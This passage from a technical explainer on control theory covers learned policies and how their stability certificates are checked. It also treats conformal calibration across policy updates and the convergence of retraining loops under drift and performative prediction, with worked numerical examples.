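For example, suppose the pole's coefficient is 2 in the model and 2.3 in reality, the expert uses u = −1.5x, and the learned policy uses u = −1.4x. Starting from x = 1, the expert moves the state to 0.5 in the model, while the learned policy moves it to 0.6 in the model and 0.9 in reality. The total gap of 0.4 consists of a policy gap of 0.1 and an uncertainty gap of 0.3.

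To limit the policy gap, Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the expert's closed loop in the model is a contraction, so that any two of its trajectories approach each other at a known rate. They train the policy to match both the expert's actions and their slopes, or how each action changes with the state. For the expert who held the pole upright with u = −1.5x, matching the slope at x = 0 would rule out both learned policies in the first table. Matching slopes also limits how fast errors grow away from the data, which is necessary for a bound based on the expert's stability. With n demonstrations, the bound on the policy gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

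An adaptive controller limits the uncertainty gap. It runs a predictor alongside the real system, treats any mismatch between them as the effect of unknown dynamics, smooths its estimate of that effect and counteracts it. In the pole example, it would learn to add about −0.3x to the action. It needs no training data, but it does need known limits on how fast the unknown forces and noise grow with the state. Its bound can also be stated as a Wasserstein ball around the model's predicted distribution. More demonstrations do not shrink the uncertainty gap's contribution to the total.

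The only test was a simulation with four state variables, 20 demonstrations and 100 test trajectories. The learned policy followed the expert well in the model, but became unstable when the simulation included unknown forces and noise. With the adaptive controller added, the gap stayed bounded. That supports the division of labour, though Gahlawat and colleagues did not compare the design with other robust controllers or try it on hardware. The theory also assumes a contraction only under the expert, while the adaptive controller requires one under the learned policy. They argue that the controller can compensate for the difference as one more disturbance.

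### Calibrating again after each update

An engineer may also improve a policy in rounds, using data from each version to design the next. Each new version visits somewhat different states, so error bounds measured on the previous version may no longer hold.

Conformal calibration is a simple way to measure such bounds. It runs the policy n times from random starting states and records the largest model error in each run. The threshold is the kth smallest of these n errors, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. A new run of the same policy then stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with 99 runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. The new run's largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls in one of the first 90 with probability 90%. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution,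 provided the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

Using the threshold as the margin r for model error in a Lyapunov condition changes the policy, and the new policy changes the errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this approach fails completely. The state x must stay at or above 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the real system moves in the opposite direction. The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, so x only rises and every calibration run is safe.

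Calibrating over runs of two time units with α = 0.1 gives r = 1.34. The new controller must keep x from falling too fast in the model, with a margin of r, so it applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x. This pushes x up in the model but down in reality, and every run crosses 0. The model error also exceeds the threshold r in every run, although the calibration was correct for the old policy. A larger margin would not help, because at x = 0 the controller applies u = r and the error is 2r.

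The correction adds an allowance for the distance between the policies. Let q be the threshold measured under the current policy π_old. If the dynamics and policies are Lipschitz, the largest error in a run can rise by at most β times the largest difference between the two policies' actions at any state in the region. The new margin must therefore satisfy

r_new ≥ q + β · max over x of ‖π_new(x) − π_old(x)‖.

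The new policy itself depends on r_new, so the unknown appears on both sides. Suppose that the right-hand side is at most q + κ|r_new − r_old| for some κ below 1. Then the smallest valid margin is

r_new = (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ) if q ≥ r_old, and r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) if q < r_old.

With κ = 0.3 and an old margin of 2, a measured threshold of 2.2 gives a new margin of 2.29, and a threshold of 1.8 gives 1.85. In the reversed system, κ is at least 2, so no larger margin satisfies the inequality once the measured error exceeds the current margin.

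Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also choose a larger error from the ranking as q, to allow for an unlucky set of calibration runs. With 200 runs, α = 0.1 and 90% confidence in the calibration, they use the 196th smallest error instead of the 181st. They prove that the margins settle near a fixed value if κ is below 1/3 and the estimation errors stay bounded. This condition is hard to meet because their formula for β grows exponentially with the length of a run. Estimating β from data can give a smaller value, but with some loss of confidence.

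They tested the method on a pendulum, a quadcopter and a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. In the maze, the target was for 90% of runs to stay within the margin. Calibrating once achieved 67%, recalibrating every round without the correction 87%, and the corrected method 99.8%. But all three methods avoided every obstacle in every run. The maze results therefore confirm that old thresholds lose their validity, but they don't show that the correction prevents collisions. The 99.8% also suggests that the corrected margin was larger than necessary. On the pendulum, calibrating once was enough.

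### Familiar states in a changed environment

Density models and disagreement between predictors both evaluate actions using old data, so they protect a system only while those data still describe it. In the earlier example of the pole with the limited motor, a hidden payload raises the coefficient from 2 to 2.6. At a tilt of 0.5, well within the data, the policy u = −1.5x applies the same action as before. The density is high, and predictors trained on the old data agree on a next tilt of 0.25, although it is actually 0.55. If nothing corrects the policy, after three steps the motor can no longer recover the pole, even though every state and action still resembles the old data.

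The same applies to a ranking policy that shows familiar items to users whose tastes have changed in response to earlier recommendations. Conformal calibration would reflect the pole's payload in the next round of runs, but the correction for the distance between policies assumes that the dynamics stay the same from round to round. The adaptive controller of Gahlawat and colleagues can respond after the first step if the payload is within the limits the controller's designers assumed and the motor is strong enough.

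## How is a stability certificate checked, and what does each check prove?

Every guarantee so far depends on inequalities that must hold at every state in a region. Training tests them only at sampled states, so V may still rise between them. A trained V is therefore only a candidate until someone checks the whole region. The checks range from simulating random trajectories to computer proofs, and they establish very different things.

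### Training against counterexamples

Most methods train and check in a loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. A learner adjusts V, and often the policy too, until the Lyapunov conditions hold at a set of sampled states.
2. A verifier searches the region for a counterexample, a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the state joins the training set and the learner starts again.
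4. If it proves that none exists, V is a certificate and the loop ends.

The earlier system that sends (a, b) to (1.5b, 0.5a) is small enough to run this loop by hand. Let V = a² + cb², so the learner only has to choose c. It starts with c = 1 and one sample, (2, 1), where V falls from 5 to 3.25. The verifier finds (0, 1), where V rises from 1 to 2.25. The learner adds this state to its samples and changes c to 5, so V falls at both. The verifier then finds (1, 0), where V rises from 1 to 1.25. Together, the two counterexamples require c to lie between 2.25 and 4. With c = 3, the next value is 0.75a² + 2.25b², which is three quarters of V, so the condition holds everywhere and the loop ends.

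A neural network has far more parameters, and correcting V at one state can make it wrong at another. Running a slow solver in every round also takes too long. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore use gradients to search for counterexamples. They start from random states and repeatedly move each one in the direction that increases the violation fastest, while keeping it inside the region. They run a formal verifier only after training. The gradient search is fast and finds many violations, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist, so the formal verifier is still necessary.

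Yang and colleagues also build some of the conditions into the networks, so they only have to check the decrease condition. Their V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any choice of weights. Their policy takes the network's output at x, subtracts its output at the target, and adds the action that holds the system there, so the target is always an equilibrium.

Yang and colleagues also changed where that condition has to hold. Earlier methods required V to fall at every state in a box, then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box. The newer method requires, at each state in the box, that either V is at least ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ, and it may reach the sides of the box. For x_next = 0.9x in two dimensions, with V the squared distance from the origin, this certifies the whole square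 from −1 to 1, which has an area of 4. The older approach certifies only the largest disc inside the square, which has an area of 3.14.

### Solvers

A satisfiability solver searches for values that make a formula true. To check a certificate, an engineer uses the solver to search for a state in the region where V does not fall. If the solver proves that no such state exists, V falls everywhere in the region.

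The solver dReal searches for states that violate the certificate's inequality, and it can handle formulas with sines, exponentials and other smooth functions, up to a small tolerance δ. If dReal proves that no violation exists, that result is exact. If it reports a violation, the state may violate only a version of the inequality tightened by δ. Near the equilibrium, even a valid V falls by less than δ, so dReal can report false violations there.

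A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It suits networks made of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each neuron gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The network is linear once all these variables are fixed, so a solver can search the combinations for the largest violation of the certificate's conditions. But Yang and colleagues note that the dynamics must also be piecewise linear. An engineer has to approximate a smooth system first, and the proof then covers only the approximation unless it allows for the approximation error.

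Bound propagation computes limits on what a network can output over a whole box of inputs, rather than looking for a violating state. The best-known tool is α,β-CROWN, which takes a function, a box of inputs, a set that should contain the outputs, and a time limit (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026, *Toward AI Trustworthiness*). It returns "true" if it proves that all outputs lie in the set, "false" if it proves that some output does not, and "unknown" if it can do neither in time. An "unknown" is not evidence against the certificate, because the computed limits may have been too loose.

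### A bound by hand

The pole's policy u = −1.5x can be written as a ReLU network with two neurons:

p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x), u = −1.5p + 1.5q.

Suppose we want to prove that a tilt between −1 and 1 is still between −1 and 1 after one step of x_next = 2x + u. Interval arithmetic passes the limits through one operation at a time:

- p and q each lie between 0 and 1;
- u lies between −1.5 and 1.5;
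- 2x lies between −2 and 2;
- x_next lies between −3.5 and 3.5.

This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. It allows for x = 1 and u = 1.5 at the same time, but the policy pushes in that direction only when the pole leans in the opposite direction.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by keeping x in the formulas. For x between −1 and 1, p is at least sx for any slope s between 0 and 1, while q is at most (1 − x)/2. Therefore

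x_next = 2x − 1.5p + 1.5q ≤ 0.75 + (1.25 − 1.5s)x.

With s = 5/6, the last term is zero and x_next is at most 0.75. By symmetry it is at least −0.75, so the interval from −1 to 1 is forward invariant. The α in the tool's name refers to adjustable slopes like s, which the tool tunes to tighten the bound.

If a bound is still too loose, branch-and-bound cuts the region into smaller pieces and checks each one separately. In this example, cutting at x = 0 is enough. For positive x, p = x and q = 0, so x_next is exactly 0.5x, and V = |x| halves. V also halves for negative x. Yang and colleagues likewise encourage the verifier to cut at the equilibrium, where the bounds have to be tightest.

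Cutting the range of tilts into pieces also makes plain interval arithmetic work, but it takes many more pieces. For tilts between l and h, both positive, interval arithmetic gives x_next ≤ 2h − 1.5l. For this bound to prove that V falls, h must be less than 1.25l. Covering the tilts from 0.1 to 1 therefore takes 11 pieces, and from 0.01 to 1 takes 21. No finite number of pieces reaches zero, which is why many checks leave out a small zone around the equilibrium.

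The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into 11 pieces on each side of zero gives 22 boxes for one variable and 22^6, or about 113 million, for six.

### Zubov's equation

A certified sublevel set may be much smaller than the true region of attraction. A theorem by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov describes a function whose sublevel set is exactly that region. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, give a version for systems that move in steps. For the pole, add up the squared tilts along the trajectory from x and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

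S(x) = x₀² + x₁² + x₂² + …, W(x) = 1 − exp(−S(x)).

If the pole comes upright, the total is finite and W is below 1; otherwise, the total is infinite and W is 1. The values below are for the motor that cannot push harder than 1.

| Starting tilt | S | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 0.994 |
| 1 or more | infinite | 1 |

Nobody has to simulate whole trajectories to find W. Since S(x) = x² + S(x_next),

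1 − W(x) = exp(−x²) (1 − W(x_next)).

This is Zubov's equation for the pole. It relates W at one state to W at the next, so a neural network can learn W by reducing the mismatch between the equation's two sides at sampled states.

Serry and colleagues also include constraints by giving each squared tilt a weight that grows without limit towards the edge of the permitted set, so a trajectory that leaves the set has an infinite total. In the earlier example with a wall at −0.1 and the loop x_next = −0.5x, W is below 1 exactly for tilts between −0.1 and 0.2, whereas the sublevel set of x² reached only 0.1. *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu, 2026) extends the idea to systems without a fixed policy, where W identifies the states from which some permitted sequence of actions leads to the target.

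A network that approximately solves the equation is a well-shaped candidate certificate that still needs checking, because, as Serry and colleagues stress, it certifies nothing by itself.

### Zubov-guided training

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses Zubov's equation to choose which states to train on. In continuous time, the equation requires the learned function W to change along a trajectory at the rate −a(1 − W²)‖x‖^p, where a and p are chosen constants. The first stage trains the policy and W together.

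Random samples mostly miss the region of attraction. For a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the box used in training. Li and colleagues therefore use gradients to move the samples until part of each batch lies where the current W is below a threshold and the rest lies where W is close to 1. Each batch needs both groups because training only on the outer states could shrink the region towards the equilibrium, and training only on the inner states would not make it grow.

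The other problem is choosing the box. The method starts with a small box and periodically simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region. It then expands the box to include the furthest states that converging trajectories pass through, plus a small margin. For the cart-pole, the limit on the cart's position grew from 0.4 to 4.8.

The second stage uses gradients to search for counterexamples and retrains on the worst ones. An extra penalty stops the corrections from distorting W's existing shape. The table gives the share of cart-pole runs that passed each test when parts of the method were removed.

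| Training | Simulated trajectories | Gradient search | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, but with random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the first stage, every run passed the trajectory test even though every candidate still had violations, so a policy can work well before it has a valid certificate.

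For the formal proof, Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to bound the slopes of networks, because checking the decrease condition in continuous time requires those bounds. If the verifier found a counterexample near an edge of the certified region, they moved the edge past it during the run and kept everything already proved.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
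| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
| Vehicle following a path, larger steering limit | 2 | 3.8 s | 114 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 76,443 s | no answer |
| Planar quadrotor, forward invariance only | 6 | 209,504 s | no result reported |

Going from two state variables to four raised the verification time from four seconds to 21 hours, about ten times as long as training took. Verifying the quadrotor took 58 hours and gave a weaker result. Li and colleagues proved that W decreases in a very thin band around the set where W ≤ 0.2, so a trajectory cannot leave that set, but their proof does not show that the trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

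For a quadrotor in three dimensions, with twelve state variables, over a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged. A longer gradient search could still often find states where the decrease condition failed. Both results can hold because a loop may be stable even though this particular W is not a Lyapunov function for it.

Li and colleagues report regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. Much of the increase comes from letting the box grow. The earlier quadrotor methods used a fixed box with a volume of at most about 5,500, so better training could not have given them the region of 6.6 million that Li and colleagues report. That figure is supported by a gradient search rather than a proof.

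### Training a certificate that is easy to check

Training on counterexamples does not account for how hard the result will be to verify. In the hand calculation, sampled tilts stayed within 0.5 of upright, while the interval bound was 3.5. Training only on samples does not penalize that difference.

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on boxes of states, and the loss for each box is the verifier's upper bound on the violation anywhere in it. After each pass through the data, they split every box that still fails in two, along whichever dimension reduces the loss most. Boxes therefore become smaller and more numerous in the hard parts of the region, while the easy parts are covered by a few large ones. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million, of which 95.6% passed by the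 end of training. The verifier then completed the proof starting from these boxes.

| System | State variables | Time with counterexample training | Time with certified training | Growth of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 16-fold |
| Planar quadrotor that estimates its state from sensors | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164-fold |

The counterexample results come from Yang and colleagues. Without reusing the training boxes, the eight-variable check had not finished after 12 hours. Even when it reused them, the verifier went through 2.7 billion boxes, and the certified region fills only about 0.1% of the box the verifier searched.

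Checking a quadrotor's certificate took Shi and colleagues 49 seconds and Li and colleagues 58 hours, partly because Shi and colleagues use a model that moves in discrete steps, so their verifier only has to compare V at two states. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound the slope of V multiplied by the system's velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose. The two groups also certified different regions.

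### Results from 2026

The quadrotor that Wei and colleagues certified in about eight minutes was also a continuous-time model. On the same task, dReal had not finished after six hours and α,β-CROWN broke off with an invalid number. Their checker uses the curvature of V. Suppose a function Φ must stay positive in an interval that extends a distance v on either side of its midpoint m. If we know only that Φ has a slope of at most K, the lowest possible value is Φ(m) − Kv. If we also compute the slope at m and know that the curvature is at most H, it is

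Φ(m) − |Φ′(m)|v − ½Hv².

The uncertain part now shrinks with the square of v, so when K and H are around 1, intervals can be roughly ten times wider and still bring it down to about 0.01. With six state variables, this cuts the number of boxes by a factor of about a million, though it still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) extends the cut at zero from the hand calculation. The neurons of a ReLU network divide the state space into regions, and V has a constant slope within each one. The program lists all the regions and checks them in parallel. To prove that V is positive, it checks only the corners of each region, because a function with a constant slope takes its lowest value at a corner. The constant slope also leaves the dynamics as the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. In one example, a candidate with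 eight neurons divides the plane into sixteen regions, and the program returns counterexamples from the ten that fail.

The program lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools, and it has certified systems that leading verifiers could not handle. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on every certificate. Faster tools can therefore make more systems practical to check, but some cases will probably remain impractical.

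Methods that train the policy together with V can adjust the policy until the proof succeeds, but a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer cannot. Song and colleagues address this case by looking for a box of states whose successors all lie in the same box, as in the hand calculation. A nonlinear system rarely has such a box, so they train an invertible network to transform the state space until one exists, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that its successors stay inside. They found a forward invariant set for all 45 test systems. The comparison method found none, though it was designed for a somewhat different problem. A forward invariant set can establish safety but not convergence.

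### What sampling proves

For systems too large for any of these tools, engineers test random states. Suppose a randomly drawn state violates the condition with probability p. Then n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.03%, this is about 5%, so if 10,000 draws show no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.03%. In general, the 95% confidence limit is about 3/n, whatever the number of state variables, so a million draws without a violation give a limit of about 0.0003%.

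This limit applies only to the distribution that produced the draws. If deployment visits some states up to k times as often as the test did, the limit on the violation probability in deployment is k times higher. Suppose the test draws evenly from a six-dimensional box, while a well-behaved policy keeps the system in the middle tenth of each dimension. That inner box has a millionth of the volume, so k is a million. In that case, 10,000 draws without a violation give no useful limit for deployment, and probably none of them fell in the inner box.

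A low probability of violation at each state can also add up over time. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.03% chance of meeting a violation, the chance of meeting at least one could be as high as 30%. Sampling whole trajectories, as Li and colleagues did with twelve state variables, is often better. A million independent trajectories without a failure would limit the share of failing starting states to 0.0003%, again only for the distribution those states came from. But a simulation has to stop, so it cannot show what happens afterwards.

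The draws must also be new. Once the learner has trained on a set of test states, a clean result on the same states means little. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a flawed candidate will pass by chance. A candidate with a violation probability of 0.03% passes a test of 10,000 draws 5% of the time. If a team retrains and retests 20 times without improvement, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 64%.

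A gradient search usually finds rare violations far more efficiently than random sampling. But the states it checks are not independent samples from a fixed distribution, so finding no violation does not bound the percentage of states that violate the certificate's conditions.

### When a passed check misleads

A check that leaves out a zone around the equilibrium can miss a fault there. Suppose the pole's motor does not respond when the tilt is below 0.01. A tilt of 0.009 doubles to 0.018, the motor halves it back to 0.009, and this repeats forever. V = |x| falls at every tilt of 0.01 or more, so a check that leaves out smaller tilts passes even though the pole never comes to rest.

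The zone that Li and colleagues leave out is a sublevel set of W, and they prove that every trajectory from the certified region enters it and stays there. In the examples they list, it takes up less than 0.1% of the region's volume. When there are many state variables, a zone with a tiny share of the volume can still be fairly wide. The cart-pole's zone has 0.003% of the volume, but if it had the same shape as the full region, it would be about 7% as wide in every direction.

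Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, close the gap with a separate proof. They add to V a quadratic term based on a linear approximation of the system, and use limits on the curvature of the dynamics to show that V falls throughout a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. dReal then needs to check only the states further out. The method requires the linear approximation to be stable, and they demonstrated it on two systems.

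A more basic fault is that the target may not be an equilibrium. For example, the policy u = 0.01 − 1.5x gives x_next = 0.5x + 0.01, which settles at a tilt of 0.02. V = |x| falls at every tilt beyond 0.02 in either direction, so a check that leaves out tilts up to 0.03 passes. But passing does not prove convergence to zero, because the pole would not stay at zero even if it started there.

Li and colleagues found this fault in two published methods. In the neural Lyapunov control method of Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), the code forces the action at the target to be zero. That is right for an upright pendulum but wrong for a vehicle on a curved path, which has to keep steering. In a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab, nothing forces the action at the target to be correct. Li and colleagues tested the published policies, and none gave the correct action there. For a mass pushed along a line, the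 policy applied a force of 0.37 at the target, where the force should have been zero. Subtracting the network's output at the target, as Yang and colleagues do, prevents this error.

Mistakes in the code can be just as damaging. Shi and colleagues report that an earlier method had produced a controller for a vertical-takeoff aircraft, but Yang and colleagues found an error in the implementation, and the training no longer worked once they corrected it.

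A checker takes the model of the dynamics as an input, so it cannot detect errors in that model. Unless the proof includes a margin for model error, it does not apply to a system that differs from the model.

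## Does repeated retraining settle down when the data keep changing?

A proof about one policy no longer applies once someone retrains it, and a platform may retrain its ranking policy every day. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) describes the routine of training a model on recent data, deploying it, collecting new data and repeating. This loop is a dynamical system, so the earlier tools apply to it. The state is now the model's parameters, θ, and the retraining procedure determines how they change. An equilibrium is a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

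### Following a moving optimum

Suppose first that the environment drifts but does not react to the model. Let J_t(θ) be the model's performance at step t, for instance the average reward of a ranking policy, and let θ*_t be the parameters that maximise it. Each training step moves the parameters uphill:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η∇J_t(θ_t).

The gradient ∇J_t gives the direction and steepness of the climb, and η is the step size. Assume that J_t is strongly concave with curvature μ, which means that it bends downwards at least as sharply as the parabola −½μ‖θ‖². If η is not too large, one step then reduces the distance to the current optimum to at most 1 − ημ times its previous value. Meanwhile the optimum moves by at most d. With e_t for the distance ‖θ_t − θ*_t‖,

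e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ)e_t + d.

This has the same form as the input-to-state bound for the pole, with drift as the disturbance. In the long run, the distance is at most d/(ημ).

Larger steps reduce this lag, but they also amplify noise, because training estimates each gradient from a limited sample of data. For a single parameter with J_t(θ) = −½μ(θ − θ*_t)² and gradient errors of standard deviation σ, the parameter fluctuates around its lagging position with standard deviation

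σ√(η/(μ(2 − ημ))).

The table uses μ = 1, d = 0.01 and σ = 1. The last column gives the root mean square distance from the optimum.

| Step size | Lag | Noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a general version of this bound with separate terms for the starting error, which fades, the noise and the drift. When drift is slow relative to noise, the best step size grows with the two-thirds power of the drift speed d. If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best step size is four times as large and the remaining distance doubles. They also show that, in this case, starting with large steps and gradually reducing them to the best size gets the model to its long-run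 accuracy sooner.

No method that uses only gradients can eliminate the lag. *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods* (Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese, 2020) proves a lower bound on the error of all such methods. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, does not avoid the trade-off. In the one-parameter example it has almost the same effect as a larger step size, and *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that it can be the worse choice under drift.

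Training on all past data with equal weight is worse still if the drift continues, because each new observation makes up a smaller share of the data. If the optimum rises by 0.01 per step, its average over 1,000 past steps is about 5 below its current value. In *Robustness to Drift and Guardrails*, an online textbook chapter on reinforcement learning for shop search, Prytula shows that after a single abrupt change, a linear ranking model fitted to the whole history ends up with a weighted average of the old and new parameters, which may suit neither period.

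### Staying where the objective is concave

The tracking bound needs strong concavity only near the optimum, provided that the parameters stay there. Suppose J_t is strongly concave within a distance r of θ*_t and the parameters are now in that region. After one step their distance from the new optimum is at most (1 − ημ)r + d. This is no larger than r exactly when

d ≤ ημr.

If the drift is faster, the parameter can fall permanently behind the optimum. For example, J_t(θ) = exp(−(θ − θ*_t)²/2) is a bell-shaped function that is concave only within a distance of 1 from its peak. Its slope never exceeds 0.61, so the parameter moves by at most 0.61η per step. With η = 0.1, it can easily follow a peak that moves by 0.01 per step. With η = 0.01, it moves by at most 0.0061 per step, so it falls behind. Beyond a distance of 1, the slope decreases, so the parameter slows down as the gap widens.

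Prytula gives a similar tracking bound for ranking policies, 2d/(ημ) plus a term proportional to η, but omits this condition. According to the chapter, the parameters stay in the concave region if they start within r/2 of the optimum and η is below μr/(4L²), where L is the largest curvature. Neither requirement limits the drift, so a model can meet both and still leave the region. For example, if r = μ = L = 1, η = 0.01 and the optimum moves by 0.02 per step, a model that starts exactly at the optimum can leave after 69 steps. The term proportional to η is also too small to cover the error from gradient noise, which shrinks only with the square root of η.

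Concavity is the harder assumption to meet. It holds for linear models fitted by least squares to sufficiently varied data, but Prytula acknowledges that the objectives of neural policies are far from concave. One reason is that different parameters can produce the same policy. Suppose a tiny network with two parameters, a and b, controls the pole using u = −abx. The pairs (0.5, 3) and (3, 0.5) both give u = −1.5x. If the objective were concave, their midpoint would do at least as well. But (1.75, 1.75) gives u = −3.06x, and the pole falls over.

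Strong concavity also fails arbitrarily close to an optimum of this network, because the objective is constant along the curve ab = 1.5. ReLU networks have such curves too, since doubling any hidden neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the policy unchanged. Prytula suggests a weaker assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared slope to be at least 2μ times the shortfall in performance. It allows flat curves of equally good parameters. The shortfall J(θ*) − J(θ) can then serve as the Lyapunov function, so the bound limits lost performance instead of distance. But someone still has to show that the inequality holds for a neural policy.

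### When the data react to the model

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied the case where deploying a model changes the data. Each model θ then has its own data distribution D(θ), and retraining chooses θ_{t+1} to minimise the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_t). A model is performatively stable if it is optimal on the data that its own deployment produces. Three constants determine whether retraining is certain to reach such a model:

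- The sensitivity ε limits the reaction. Changing θ by a distance a moves D(θ) by at most εa in Wasserstein distance, with p = 1.
- The smoothness β limits how much the data matter. Moving a data point by a distance b changes the gradient of the loss by at most βb.
- The strong convexity μ is the curvature of the loss, which has to bend upwards at least as sharply as ½μ‖θ‖².

Take two deployed models at a distance a from each other. Their data distributions differ by at most εa, so the average gradients of the loss differ by at most βεa at every θ. With curvature μ, such a difference can move the minimum by at most βεa/μ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/μ. If

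εβ/μ < 1,

retraining is a contraction and converges to a single stable model from any start. The distance to that model is a Lyapunov function for the retraining loop.

Hardt gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watching time. In the simplest version, the prediction is one number θ and the data have mean 1 + sθ. With the loss ½(z − θ)², both β and μ are 1 and ε is |s|. Retraining sets the prediction to the mean of the latest data, so θ_{t+1} = 1 + sθ_t.

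| Round | s = 0.5 | s = 1.5 | s = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | 0.63 |
| Long run | 2 | diverges | 0.67 |

For s between 0 and 1, the prediction converges to 1/(1 − s). At s = 1, it rises by 1 every round, and no stable prediction exists. At s = 1.5, the formula gives a stable prediction of −2, but each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from that value by 1.5.

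A negative s describes a self-defeating prediction, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers to other roads. When s is below −1, the predictions swing more widely with each full retraining, but smaller updates can stop this. With s = −3, for example, full retraining gives 0, 1, −2, 7, −20, while moving only a quarter of the way to the retrained model brings the prediction to its stable value, 0.25, in one step. Smaller updates do not help when s is above 1, because full retraining moves the prediction directly away from the stable value and a smaller update moves it in the same direction.

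*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) points out that only deployment changes the data, so an operator can choose how many training steps to take between deployments. For the reasons above, a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) makes the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters, so two networks that make the same predictions produce the same data.

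### Drift and reaction together

Suppose the mean is now b_t + sθ, where b_t rises by 0.01 per round for reasons unrelated to the prediction θ. With full retraining every round, the prediction trails the current stable value by 0.01/(1 − s)². This lag is 0.01 when the data don't react to the prediction (s = 0), 0.04 at s = 0.5 and 1.0 at s = 0.9. At s = 0.9, the stable value, b_t/(1 − s), moves ten times as fast as b_t, and each round of retraining closes only a tenth of the gap. A loop just below the threshold is therefore stable but follows changes in its environment very slowly.

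Lee and Zrnic prove a general bound on the total extra loss of the retrained models compared with the moving sequence of stable models. The bound is proportional to the initial distance between the two sequences plus the total distance the stable model travels, and it grows as the loop approaches the threshold.

They also show that people who do not react can stabilise the loop. If at least a share α of the data always comes from such people, retraining converges when (1 − α)εβ/μ < 1. With s = 1.5 and half the data unaffected by the model, the effective s is 0.75, so retraining converges. But the unaffected data can also drift. Lee and Zrnic tested this with credit records from 30,000 people, using simulated applicants who adjust whatever features they can to improve their scores. A larger share of non-reacting people increased the extra loss when that group changed at random in every round,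 but reduced it when the group stayed the same. A formula generated the applicants' reactions, so the experiment checks the theory but doesn't measure how strongly real borrowers react.

When the model learns by small gradient steps, data gathered under the current model give slightly wrong gradients for finding the stable model. Cutler and colleagues show that this error shrinks in proportion to the current model's distance from the stable one, and that their tracking bounds remain essentially as tight in this setting.

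### A stable model need not be the best

Retraining finds the best model for the data that the current model produced, but does not account for how the next model will change the data again. The loss a platform incurs by deploying a model θ is its performative risk, the average loss of θ on the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it. A performatively optimal model minimises this risk.

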